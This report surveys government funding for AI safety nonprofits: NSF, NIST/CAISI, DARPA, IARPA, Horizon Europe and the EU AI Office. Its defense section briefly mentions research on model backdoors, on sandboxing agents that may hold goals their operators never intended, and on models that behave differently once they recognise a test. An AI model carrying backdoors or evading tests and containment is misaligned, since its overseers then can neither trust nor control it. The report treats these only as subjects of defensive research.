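| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems | September 2026 | Some, for safety in robots and other machines |
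| From Sequence to Function | October 2026 | A supporting role in biosecurity |
| Computation at the Limit of Physics | November 2026 | Very little |

The first topic mentions AI-driven imaging, but NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging* announcement excludes software that is not part of a working instrument. The last topic is about computers that use much less energy.

The physical systems topic, first announced as "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems", is the best match. Its examples include machines that adapt when they lose their network connection, groups of robots that learn together, and training data that prepares robots for unpredictable people. A nonprofit could propose a technology for keeping such systems within safe limits. But most AI safety nonprofits study language models and software agents, so they would have to hire roboticists or join a team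 that has them. The deadline is January 7, 2027, so a group that began in December would struggle to assemble a credible team.

From Sequence to Function concerns the design of proteins and genomes. Applicants must assess the risk of dangerous changes to organisms and plan how to reduce it. A nonprofit that studies how AI could help people make biological weapons might do this work as a subcontractor. Written proposals are due on February 8, 2027.

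NSF could add a topic on AI safety later. It asked the public for new topic ideas until October 30, 2026, and Russell, who helped set up the organization that became CAISI, knows the subject. But NSF said in September that its latest three topics completed the 2026 list, and in December it described the five as its topics for 2026–2027. A nonprofit therefore cannot count on a suitable call in the next year.

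### The first selections

On December 7, 2026, NSF announced that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams, all working on sensing and imaging. One is Theia Labs, which wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue. It operates under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that creates independent research organizations. Another team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is developing microscopes designed for use with AI. The selections suggest that both specialist nonprofits and large universities can win awards, at least at this stage.

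The seven awards would cost at most $10.5 million, or $1.5 million each, which is less than 1% of the money NSF has announced for X-Labs. Most of the rest depends on which teams reach Phase 1. When NSF previewed the program, it expected to pick two to four teams per topic initially, then continue with only one or two. If it still plans to continue with only one or two, at least five of these seven teams will not advance.

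The schedule has also slipped. NSF originally expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026. After the May launch, it planned to start Phase 0 in November, and then announced its choices in December. Phase 1 for this topic is due to begin in August 2027, more than a year after the proposal deadline of July 13, 2026. A nonprofit that lost its main donor today could not use X-Labs to replace the money in time, even if one of NSF's topics suited it.

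### What NIST and CAISI offer

CAISI, which NIST has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests advanced AI models and helps develop methods for evaluating them. Its best-known outside agreements are with AI developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that those three companies signed after OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements cover research and testing, and don't create a grant program for nonprofits.

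CAISI plans to bring in outside expertise through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Federal hiring could hurt a small organization by taking its staff. A guest researcher post might give a nonprofit useful experience of how the government tests models, but the nonprofit should find out who will pay the researcher's salary before agreeing.

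CAISI's budget leaves little room for grants. Granted's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* describes a $55 million allocation for fiscal year 2026, of which $10 million pays for CAISI's operations. The article stresses that the allocation is an operating budget, not a research grant. The $10 million is less than a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

The easiest opportunity for nonprofits to access is membership in the NIST AI Consortium. NIST founded it as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organizations. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name and widened the consortium's purpose to include innovation and adoption. Some of its groups still work on topics close to AI safety, including evaluation methods and chemical and biological security.

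Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. US law allows the laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but not money. NIST also expects members to contribute expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. For the hypothetical nonprofit, which spends $200,000 a year per employee, having one person work on the consortium one day a week would cost about $40,000 a year, which donors would have to pay.

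Membership also restricts what an organization can say. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST gives members a fixed statement about their participation and tells them to make no other public statements about the consortium. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but NIST asks them to submit outside pieces, such as op-eds, for clearance. A group that often comments on US AI policy should find out which pieces need clearance before it signs.

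The consortium may still be worth the cost to a nonprofit that wants its evaluation methods to become standard practice. Organizations, including foreign ones, can apply at any time, and NIST selects qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. Commenting on NIST's drafts is a cheaper way to influence its work. Until February 22, 2027, anyone can comment, without joining the consortium, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something.

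NIST awards some research money through its Measurement Science and Engineering grants. The notice NIST (2025) published in May lists AI among many eligible subjects and allows projects of up to five years. FundHub's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs*, an entry in a Washington State funding directory, lists nonprofits as eligible. Granted lists awards of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for the program run by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

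At the top of that range, a one-year grant would pay for about 63% of the hypothetical nonprofit's $800,000 project. If the nonprofit spread the work over two years, the grant could cover all of it, and NIST did not require applicants to contribute their own money. The best candidates would be projects that improve measurement methods, such as a way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. NIST expected to make about 300 awards across all subjects, from neutron research to manufacturing, so few might be for AI.

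That notice closed on September 15, 2026. A nonprofit with a suitable measurement project should ask the Information Technology Laboratory whether it plans another, because even a modest multi-year grant would provide steadier income than UK AISI's short projects.

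## Defense and intelligence research programs

Two US national security agencies also fund research close to AI safety, mainly because the military and the intelligence services want to use AI themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) serves the intelligence agencies. They award much of their money through contracts and other transaction agreements, which aren't strictly grants.

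DARPA had a budget of $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Nonprofits other than universities received about 4% of its research money in 2020. That would be roughly $140 million a year, nearly four times the first round of the UK's Alignment Project. But most of it probably went to large institutes whose main business is government research.

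### How the agencies buy research

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, an expert the agency hires for a limited term, typically less than five years according to DARPA's *Program Managers* page. The manager chooses the problem, sets the milestones and oversees the teams. A nonprofit that has found a sympathetic manager therefore can't assume that the next one will care about the same subject.

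The manager's office then publishes a broad agency announcement, a call that describes a problem and lets applicants choose the method. This process can move quickly. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for a program on mathematical guarantees for generative AI, came out on June 4. Ten days later the agency held a "proposers day", where applicants can hear about a program and look for partners. Two-page abstracts were due on June 25. DARPA replied to each abstract and explained its reasons, and only teams it encouraged could send a full proposal, which was due on August 13.

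DARPA's reviewers judge each proposal against published criteria, not against other proposals. For the AI Quantified program, scientific merit counted most, then contribution to DARPA's mission, then whether the costs were realistic. The agency warned applicants against cutting costs by proposing low-risk ideas or using junior staff, so a small nonprofit gains little by bidding low. DARPA can still reject a good proposal if the money runs out.

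Successful applicants then negotiate an agreement. According to DARPA's *Proposer Instructions*, the contracting officer has the final say on whether it is a contract or another type of agreement. DARPA can also accept only part of a proposal, so a nonprofit that has joined a larger team risks having its part dropped.

The last step is a go/no-go review, in which the agency decides whether to fund the next phase. AI Quantified has two 18-month phases, each ending in an evaluation. One test in the first phase is whether a team's mathematical method can predict a model's score on a specific problem to within 5%. Teams also have monthly calls with the government and had to budget for seven trips. Missing a target does not necessarily end an award, but a nonprofit should treat only the first phase as firm income.

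IARPA works in much the same way. According to an archived copy of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it sets no standard award size or number of awards and asks applicants to propose "mid-term and final exams" for their own projects.

### The programs closest to AI safety

DARPA and IARPA both studied attacks on machine learning before chatbots became popular. DARPA's GARD program, announced in 2019, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool a model. IARPA's TrojAI program looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave. The newer programs vary widely in how closely they match the work of AI safety nonprofits.

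| Program | Opened | Subject | Published size and length | Fit with nonprofits' work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | 2026 | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack | Up to $1.5 million in the first cycle; 12 months | Very close |
| CLARA (DARPA) | 2026 | AI that combines learning with formal reasoning | Up to $2 million; 15 months plus an optional 9 | Close for verification groups |
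| AI Quantified (DARPA) | 2024 | Predicting what generative AI can do | No award size; 36 months | Close for theory groups |
| SABER (DARPA) | 2025 | Attacks on battlefield AI | No figure | Weak |
| BENGAL (IARPA) | 2023 | Flaws in language models | No figure | Moderate |

**AI Forge** has the research agenda most familiar to AI safety nonprofits, and much of it resembles work at METR and Redwood Research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) report asks for ways to trace why an agent failed after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. It also asks for secure sandboxes (restricted environments) designed on the assumption that the agent inside may have goals its operators did not intend, and for tests that still predict real behavior when a model recognizes it is being tested.

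But those organizations cannot lead a project. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's official website, limits lead applicants to US universities and military academies. Each may submit one abstract per cycle, and cycles should come about every six months. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, signs a subcontract with each winning university. The university can hire subcontractors and consultants with Riverside Research's approval. The site lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so it is too early to know how often universities will share the money.

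The first cycle's $1.5 million cap covers labor and overhead, while the program budgets for cloud computing separately. The hypothetical nonprofit's $800,000 project would take more than half of a full award, and few universities would pass on that much. A fifth of the award, $300,000, is more plausible. If the main donor left and the $300,000 paid for work that donor used to fund, the nonprofit's reserve would last almost five and a half months instead of a little over four.

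**CLARA** could help more. The DARPA program combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions using explicit logical rules, so that people can check and explain what a system does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives a limit of $2 million per project. If DARPA covered the hypothetical nonprofit's full overhead, two years of its project would cost $1.6 million.

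An award of that length would also protect the nonprofit for longer. Its reserve would last seven and a half months if the donor left at any point in the first 16 months. But the last nine months of a CLARA award are optional. If DARPA stopped after month 15, the reserve would last that long only if the donor left in the first seven and a half months.

**AI Quantified** tries to replace trial-and-error testing with theory. DARPA's *AIQ* page argues that a model's answers to a quiz are a poor guide to how it will respond to a reworded question, let alone how it will behave in real use. Some teams develop the mathematics and others test it on open models such as Llama; DARPA does not allow one organization to do both. The software company Kitware leads the testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. A year into the program, Shafto's conference talk *Combining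 theory and benchmarks* still described current evaluation as offering "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

**SABER** is further from the nonprofits' work than its subject suggests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* describes tools that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would use on military ground and air vehicles. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) excludes language models because the program covers "discriminative" AI, which classifies inputs such as camera images. DARPA acknowledged that experience attacking language models might carry over.

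According to IARPA's program page, **BENGAL** researches the threats and vulnerabilities of language models so that intelligence analysts can use them safely for tasks such as summarizing foreign-language material. The program's interest in bias and false statements overlaps only partly with AI safety research on catastrophic risks. IARPA published the technical description in October 2023, and MeriTalk reported that the agency's director later said it had chosen the teams.

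IARPA has since moved toward faster purchases. On April 29, 2026, it opened five AI programs meant to produce tools that intelligence agencies can use directly (IARPA, 2026). Executive Gov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* reports that the awards are other transaction agreements for prototypes. In September, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) described another new route for buying emerging technology. A nonprofit with a working testing tool might find a buyer through these channels, but they look less promising for a nonprofit that mainly publishes papers.

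A group whose idea fits none of these programs can respond to an office-wide announcement, which DARPA's offices use to collect proposals outside their current programs. The latest is the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), dated August 28.

### Which nonprofits take part

The nonprofits that win defense research money are mostly large institutes built for such work. SRI International, a Californian institute that has worked under government contracts for decades, had a team on TrojAI. Noblis, which calls itself a nonprofit science and technology company, pitched for BENGAL. Its *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Emrey, 2023) lists the Navy, the FBI and NASA among its customers. The pitch does not show that Noblis won an award, but it does show the kind of organization that competes for one. These institutes already have contract lawyers, security officers, and accounting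 systems that satisfy government auditors.

RAND is a special case because it runs several federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term work for particular agencies. DARPA lets such centers compete only if they show that the private sector does not offer the same work and their government sponsor confirms in writing that they may apply. AI Forge excludes them completely. DARPA also bars an organization from advising its offices under contract while doing technical research for it, which can affect institutes that do both.

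Documented cases of small AI safety nonprofits in these programs are hard to find. Some may work as unpublicized subcontractors, since agencies and lead contractors tend to announce only the lead organization. Even so, a small nonprofit that seeks defense money would probably be among the first of its peers to do so.

As with NSF, the realistic route is to work under an established university or contractor. A good time to look for one is before the proposers day, since the AI Quantified call left only 11 days between that meeting and the abstract deadline. The nonprofit would depend on the lead organization for payment and would probably have less contact with the program manager, but it would avoid some of the paperwork.

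### Publication, security and accounting

The most important question about a defense award is whether the agency classes the work as "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Researchers can publish papers on unclassified fundamental research without DARPA's review. For any other work, they need DARPA's written approval before sharing anything they develop under the award outside the project.

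The second set of terms could be a serious problem for a nonprofit that tests AI models. If its researchers found a dangerous flaw in a commercial model during the project, they would need DARPA's permission to tell the model's developer. FAR.AI would presumably refuse these terms, given its policy on publication.

The programs closest to AI safety mostly don't restrict publication. DARPA expected AI Quantified to consist of fundamental research and encouraged teams to release their code under open licenses. AI Forge requires fundamental research and expects a permissive open-source license. Restrictions are more likely to apply to work like SABER's, because DARPA limits publication when results could reveal the performance of military systems.

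A nonprofit subcontractor might do publishable research within a restricted project, provided the lead organization makes that case in the proposal. DARPA makes the final decision, so the nonprofit should get the decision on its own work in writing before it starts. DARPA reviews press releases and other publicity even for fundamental research, which could slow down a group that publicizes its results widely.

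The same classification determines most of the security requirements. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not formally secret) must meet the NIST SP 800-171 security standard on the computers they use for it. Fundamental research is exempt, but if the work stops being fundamental during the award, the requirements begin to apply, according to DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* for procurement contracts. AI Forge also requires basic safeguards for federal contract information, although a university can apply before it has them fully in place. Both agencies' work can involve further checks on foreign staff.

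Accounting requirements are harder to avoid. A nonprofit negotiating a cost-reimbursement contract must either have an accounting system that the Defense Contract Audit Agency has found adequate or complete a form that starts the review. Few ten-person nonprofits have such a system. Above a certain contract value, the nonprofit must also certify its cost figures unless it gets an exception. Other transaction agreements may allow simpler terms, but a nonprofit cannot insist on one.

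A long award makes these costs easier to justify, because the nonprofit sets up its systems once and uses them for several years. That favors a three-year program such as AI Quantified over AI Forge, whose projects last a year. Computers and accounting systems that meet the rules would also help with the next contract, but only if the nonprofit wants more defense work.

### The dispute over taking defense money

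The best argument for taking defense money is that militaries will use AI anyway, where failures kill people. DARPA says its systems may have to act faster than humans can supervise them, and that AI companies neglect the resulting problems because solving them brings no quick profit. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA, "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure". A nonprofit worried about humans losing control of AI has good reason to care whether military systems stay under control.

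Some people in the AI safety community agree. The introduction to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the program's work "a crucial step to ensure alignment research gets deployed into government and military applications".

Others object to military work on principle. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and Google later let the contract lapse. Google can survive losing a few researchers over such a dispute, but for a nonprofit with ten staff, two resignations could cost more than a $300,000 subcontract brings in.

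Taking the money also risks changing what a nonprofit works on. DARPA judged AI Quantified proposals partly on whether the team could move its technology into use "in such a way as to enhance U.S. defense". According to NSF, AI Forge rests on the hypothesis that its research will speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Someone who thinks AI is already spreading too fast might see that as a harm. DARPA wants sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness". A safety researcher might conclude that an agent should run much more slowly, or that the military should not deploy it at all, and neither conclusion fits that goal well.

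Eight leading AI developers helped choose AI Forge's research challenges, and DARPA tells companies on its *AI Forge* page that taking part can "expand national security credibility". A nonprofit that takes no money from developers should ask who supplies its project's computing and model credits.

These concerns matter more for some programs than for others. AI Forge and AI Quantified pay for research that many AI safety groups already want to do, and the results should be public, so the risk to a nonprofit's agenda is fairly small. The risk to its reputation remains, because critics may care more about who paid than what the research was. Testing battlefield systems under publication limits is a much bigger change from the work these groups want to do, and it would be hard to defend as a way of protecting an independent research agenda.

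A nonprofit should settle this with its board, staff and main donors before a suitable call appears. The AI Quantified call gave applicants three weeks to write an abstract, which is too short to also find a partner and hold that debate.

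## EU research funding under Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027. It funds only civilian work, so a nonprofit that takes its money avoids the dispute over defense funding. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages much of the program's digital research, lists a 2026 budget of €307.3 million for those topics. That is about $353 million at a rough rate of $1.15 to the euro, or ten times the first round of the UK's Alignment Project. But only a small part of it is for anything close to AI safety, and a nonprofit normally can't apply alone.

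### From work program to grant agreement

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists the subjects it will fund in a work program that usually covers two years. Most AI topics are in the part called Digital, Industry and Space. A late draft of the 2026–2027 edition, *Horizon Europe* (European Commission, 2025), is 302 pages long. Separate annexes contain the rules common to all topics and are 44 pages long in the draft of *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2025* (European Commission).

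Each topic sets out the results the Commission wants, the type of project, the budget and the deadline. The University of Cambridge (2026) tells its researchers that these grants have "very specific call topics" and require partners in several countries. Many topics also specify a technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in use). Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2027-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-11* page lists a 2027 topic connected to the EU's AI strategy whose projects are expected to start at level 2 (a concept on paper) and reach level 4 (a technology that works in the laboratory). A group that writes only theory or policy papers would need partners who build the technology.

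Some topics are "open", which lets applicants choose from a wider range of approaches. Reviewers judge proposals for these topics by the same criteria as other proposals, according to the introduction to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* program for 2026–2027.

Applicants then form a consortium, which normally needs at least three independent organizations in three different countries. One must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in member states or associated countries, which pay to join the program. The partners divide the project into work packages, and one of them, the coordinator, submits the proposal and deals with the Commission.

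Consortia often take shape before small nonprofits hear about them. On June 24, 2025, the Universidad Politecnica de Valencia (2025) was seeking partners on a matchmaking site for a proposal on general-purpose AI. The deadline was still 100 days away, but the university had already divided the work into at least six packages, including legal analysis, the release of open-source tools, and pilots in healthcare, finance and education. A nonprofit that responded could probably have taken on part of a package, but would have had little influence over the overall design.

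Independent experts score each proposal out of five for scientific excellence, expected impact, and the quality of the plan. A proposal normally needs at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. The Commission then funds proposals from the top of the ranking until the topic's budget runs out, so a proposal that passes every threshold can still go unfunded.

Winning applicants sign a grant agreement with the Commission or one of its agencies. The Commission sets nearly all the terms of that agreement, but a nonprofit can negotiate the consortium agreement that the partners sign among themselves, which covers voting, the division of payments, and access to one another's results. Partners generally own the results they produce. EU institutions get free access to those results for noncommercial policy work, a much narrower right than the license the Alignment Project takes.

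### Funding rates and lump sums

The share of costs that Horizon Europe pays depends on the type of project and on whether the partner is a nonprofit. An organization counts as a nonprofit if its legal form or statutes prevent it from distributing profits.

| Type of project | Typical purpose | Rate for nonprofits | Rate for companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and innovation action | New knowledge, methods or early prototypes | 100% | 100% |
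| Innovation action | Testing and demonstrating a technology closer to market | 100% | Usually 70% |
| Coordination and support action | Networks, standards and shared services | 100% | 100% |

A Horizon Europe topic can set a funding rate lower than the standard one. The rate applies only to eligible costs, which include a flat 25% for overhead, so even a grant with a 100% rate may not cover everything the nonprofit spends.

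The Commission can fund any of these types of project through a lump-sum grant. Applicants estimate their costs in the proposal, and the Commission fixes the total before work starts, applying the same funding rates. It then pays for completed work packages without asking what each one cost. According to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme to drive AI*, lump sums now cover half of the 2026–2027 call budget.

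Lump sums suit a small nonprofit because they remove most of the financial reporting to the Commission. They are also less risky than NSF's X-Labs milestones, since the consortium is paid for doing the work it promised, whether or not it gets the result it hoped for. The main danger is that if another partner, such as a university, doesn't finish its part of a shared package, the Commission can withhold some of the payment for that package, even if the nonprofit did its own part. A nonprofit should therefore ask for a package of its own, or for a clause in the consortium agreement that protects its share.

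### Calls on trustworthy and safe AI

The topic closest to AI safety research opened in 2025. It was a research and innovation action on ways to evaluate general-purpose AI, which includes large language models. Ideal-ist, a network that helps applicants for EU digital funding, reproduces the text on its page *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. On CORDIS, its database of research projects, the Commission explains that traditional evaluations "often fail to capture the full spectrum of abilities" of these models. The Commission wanted new tools and benchmarks to assess reliability, fairness and alignment with human values. METR and FAR.AI already do work of this kind, although they pay less attention to fairness.

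The table puts this topic next to the other relevant funding from 2025 to 2027.

| Year | Topic or call | Budget | Room for AI safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Part of a €132 million call | A great deal |
| 2025 | Robust and trustworthy generative AI for robotics | No figure | Some |
| 2026 | Trustworthy AI services, data and strategic autonomy | €221.8 million | Depends on the topic |
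| 2027 | Eleven digital topics that opened in November 2026 | No figure | Depends on the topic |

The €132 million listed on Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DATA-03* page covered several other topics, including software engineering for AI. The 2026 figure also overstates the money for safety, because the €221.8 million call funds robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds as well, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026). "Trustworthy" in the title of an EU call can mean protecting privacy or complying with regulations, and neither has much to do with losing control of an advanced system.

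HaDEA counts 18 digital topics in 2026, with an average budget of about €17 million. The Commission often splits a budget of that size among several projects. Ideal-ist puts the digital budget for 2026 and 2027 together at €678.3 million, including some cross-cutting calls outside the Digital, Industry and Space program, so more than half of the money seems to be for 2027 and those cross-cutting calls.

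Some of the AI funding pays for making models more capable. Ideal-ist lists another 2025 topic that called for general-purpose models with better formal reasoning, mathematical problem-solving and long-term planning. The topic also called for models that could estimate their own confidence, which would help with safety. A nonprofit could join such a project to work on the confidence estimates, but it would be helping a consortium whose main purpose was to build stronger models. Some staff and donors would object to that as strongly as others object to defense work.

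### UK, Swiss and American organizations

The UK has been an associated country since 2024, and Switzerland since 2025. Organizations in both countries can join or coordinate most projects and receive EU money for their work. Both countries count toward the three-country minimum, but a consortium still needs a partner inside the EU. A London nonprofit could apply with partners in Zurich and Berlin, but not with partners in Zurich and Tokyo.

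Japan is the newest associated country. EUbusiness's *Japan officially joins EU's Horizon Europe research programme* (2026) reported in July that Japanese researchers could now take part on equal terms with those from EU states. Canada joined the collaborative part of the program in 2024, which makes Canadian nonprofits such as LawZero eligible for many of the same topics.

The United States is not associated with Horizon Europe, so an American nonprofit that joins a consortium usually has to pay for its own work and doesn't count toward the three-country minimum. The Commission can fund an American participant if the topic explicitly allows it or if it considers the participant essential to the project. An American group can also set up a separate European organization with its own staff, but that is a lot of work for one grant. Some AI topics further restrict participants from outside the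 EU, including those in associated countries, so applicants have to check each topic's conditions.

### Joining a project or leading one

If the hypothetical nonprofit were based in Berlin and joined a three-year, €5 million project with nine other partners, an equal share would be €500,000, or about $192,000 a year. That would pay for roughly one full-time employee at the nonprofit's average annual cost of $200,000, including overhead.

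If the $192,000 paid for work that the main donor used to fund, and the donor then left, the nonprofit's reserve would last about five months instead of a little over four. The nonprofit would have this small amount of extra time at almost any point in the three years. A six-month UK grant could give more protection at the start but none after it ended. The Commission also pays part of the grant in advance, so the nonprofit would need less of its own cash to begin work.

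If the nonprofit coordinated the project and received a fifth of the budget, or €1 million, its yearly income from the grant would double to about $383,000, and the reserve would last almost six months. But a coordinator has to collect reports from every partner, distribute payments and handle disputes. If this work took one full-time employee, it would cost the extra $192,000 a year and leave no more money for research than an ordinary partner gets.

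Leading a project lets an organization shape the research plan, which may be worth the work to a group with a clear agenda. But for its first EU grant, a ten-person nonprofit should join a project led by a university or institute that has coordinated one before. CORDIS lists how much EU money each partner in a funded project receives, so the nonprofit can look up the coordinator's previous projects to see how much partners of a similar size received.

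The coordinator does most of the work of forming a consortium, but partners also have to supply budgets and staff details, agree on the division of work, and review drafts, all without pay. They also depend on people they may hardly know. If a consortium has only three members, a partner that leaves shortly before the deadline can make the proposal ineligible.

The Commission's slow planning is a bigger problem for AI safety than for most fields. Officials had drafted the general-purpose AI topic, with its final title, by May 30, 2024, but the call didn't open until May 6, 2025, and it closed on October 2. A three-year project that started in mid-2026 would finish in 2029, five years after officials chose its subject. Evaluation methods can become obsolete much faster. Applicants should therefore propose methods that they can apply to new models, and avoid promising detailed tests of current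 ones.

One advantage of the long timetable is that applicants can learn about topics early. The European Commission released its draft 2025 program before adopting it to give potential applicants a rough idea of what to expect. Officials were already working on the 2026–2027 topics in February 2025, 21 months before the 2027 calls opened. A nonprofit that reads drafts when they appear has time to approach coordinators before their consortia are full.

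Two parts of Horizon Europe demand less from a small group. Some consortia run their own competitions and pass money to outside organizations, normally up to €60,000 each. That would cover less than a tenth of the hypothetical nonprofit's $800,000 project, but the nonprofit would gain some experience of EU rules without joining a consortium. The European Research Council is a better choice for theoretical work. It funds individual researchers on subjects they choose, and its awards for early-career scientists normally go up to €1.5 million over five years. The researcher needs a doctorate and an eligible host organization, which can be a nonprofit. Reviewers weigh academic achievement heavily, so these awards suit a group whose researchers have strong publication records.

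### Tenders from the European AI Office

The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, also pays for safety research by buying evaluations to help it enforce the EU AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models among other things. These purchases are contracts, so Horizon Europe's consortium rules and funding rates do not apply.

The main example is a 2025 tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* announced the tender before it opened and valued it at €9.08 million (about $10.4 million), divided into six lots. Five lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society, and the sixth was for software to run evaluations. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, which is separate from Horizon Europe, according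 to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). BABL AI reported the launch on July 17 and gave a deadline of August 25, so bidders had to work much faster than Horizon applicants do.

AI safety nonprofits did well in the tender. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI, a Californian group, won the CBRN lot and will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, lists SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the consortium's other members. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the American center, which therefore pays outside groups for some testing even though it has little grant money.

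*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post by the owner of an EU procurement company, uses this tender to argue that AI safety groups are missing a good source of income. The author has an interest in more groups bidding, and the title exaggerates what one group could win. The post lists the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyberattack lot at €2 million. If six members shared the CBRN lot equally, each would get €300,000, or about $345,000.

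Groups that evaluate models still have a strong reason to bid, because the tender covered work they already do, while most Horizon topics would require them to change what they work on. A nonprofit could also add any profit from the contract to its reserve. But a group that insists on publishing should read the draft contract before bidding, and a group that mainly does basic research would probably find Horizon Europe more suitable.

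### The program that begins in 2028

In July 2025, the Commission proposed the next research program, which will keep the name Horizon Europe and run from 2028 to 2034. The Commission proposed a budget of €175 billion, nearly double the current program's initial budget of about €95.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the program, and so far neither has accepted the Commission's plan unchanged.

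In June 2026, Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, proposed cutting the research budget to just under €168 billion, according to News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026). Later that month the member states agreed on a negotiating position for the program's rules. ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026) explains that the position is partial because it leaves the finances open. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) thought the text improved on the Commission's proposal but had concerns about how the program would be run and how open it would be.

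*EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's research committee voted on November 10 for a larger Horizon budget of €200 billion. The committee also proposed two fast-track schemes for research and innovation projects, and a council of at least 30 experts from science, industry and civil society to help draft calls. The schemes could help AI safety groups if they let topics keep up with the technology, and the council might give someone from the field a say in choosing those topics. These are proposals, and the full Parliament had yet to approve the committee's position.

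The outcome depends on the EU's overall budget, and talks on that were going badly at the end of November. Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026) reported a proposal to cut the whole budget by 10%, which members of Parliament threatened to reject. Days later the member states' leaders failed to reach a deal at a summit in Brussels, and Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) described serious doubt about an agreement by the end of the year. If research took a proportional share of a 10% cut, the €175 billion would fall to about €158 billion. That would still be far more than the current program had, so the topics the Commission chooses and when the first calls open matter more to a nonprofit than the total.

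Those calls could be late. ERA-LEARN's *Horizon Europe 2028-34 (FP10)* timeline shows negotiations ending before the end of 2027, which leaves little or no room for delay. EU leaders settled the last long-term budget in December 2020, and the Commission did not adopt the main work program until June 2021, almost six months after Horizon Europe officially began. The UK and Switzerland must also agree on terms for joining the new program. A nonprofit that wants EU money before 2029 should therefore look first at the 2027 topics, which are already open.

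## Who may apply, and limits on foreign staff and partners

Funders restrict applicants by legal form, location, finances and sometimes age, so a nonprofit can rule out many schemes before it starts a proposal. US agencies also look at the foreign ties of a project's researchers, and NSF X-Labs bars citizens of four countries from leading roles. These rules affect AI safety nonprofits more than most applicants, since many are only a few years old and hire internationally.

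### Organizations that are not universities

| Funder | Position of an independent nonprofit | Main checks on the organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI (Alignment Project) | Can lead from any country | Registration, fraud risk, financial viability |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Usually limited to specific calls | Ownership, audited accounts, internal policies |
| NSF | Can lead many calls if it does research in the US | Federal registration, basic management information |
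| Horizon Europe | Can join or coordinate from an eligible country | Legal status, and the finances of most coordinators |

The Alignment Project had the most open rules, since it admitted registered nonprofits from any country. UK AISI reports that the project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Each applicant still had to pass checks on its legal registration, fraud risk and finances, and UK AISI stopped any application that failed. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets no minimum for reserves. The hypothetical nonprofit has three months of reserves and gets 70% of its income from one donor, so it would look more fragile than a university. It should have recent accounts and signed donor commitments ready.

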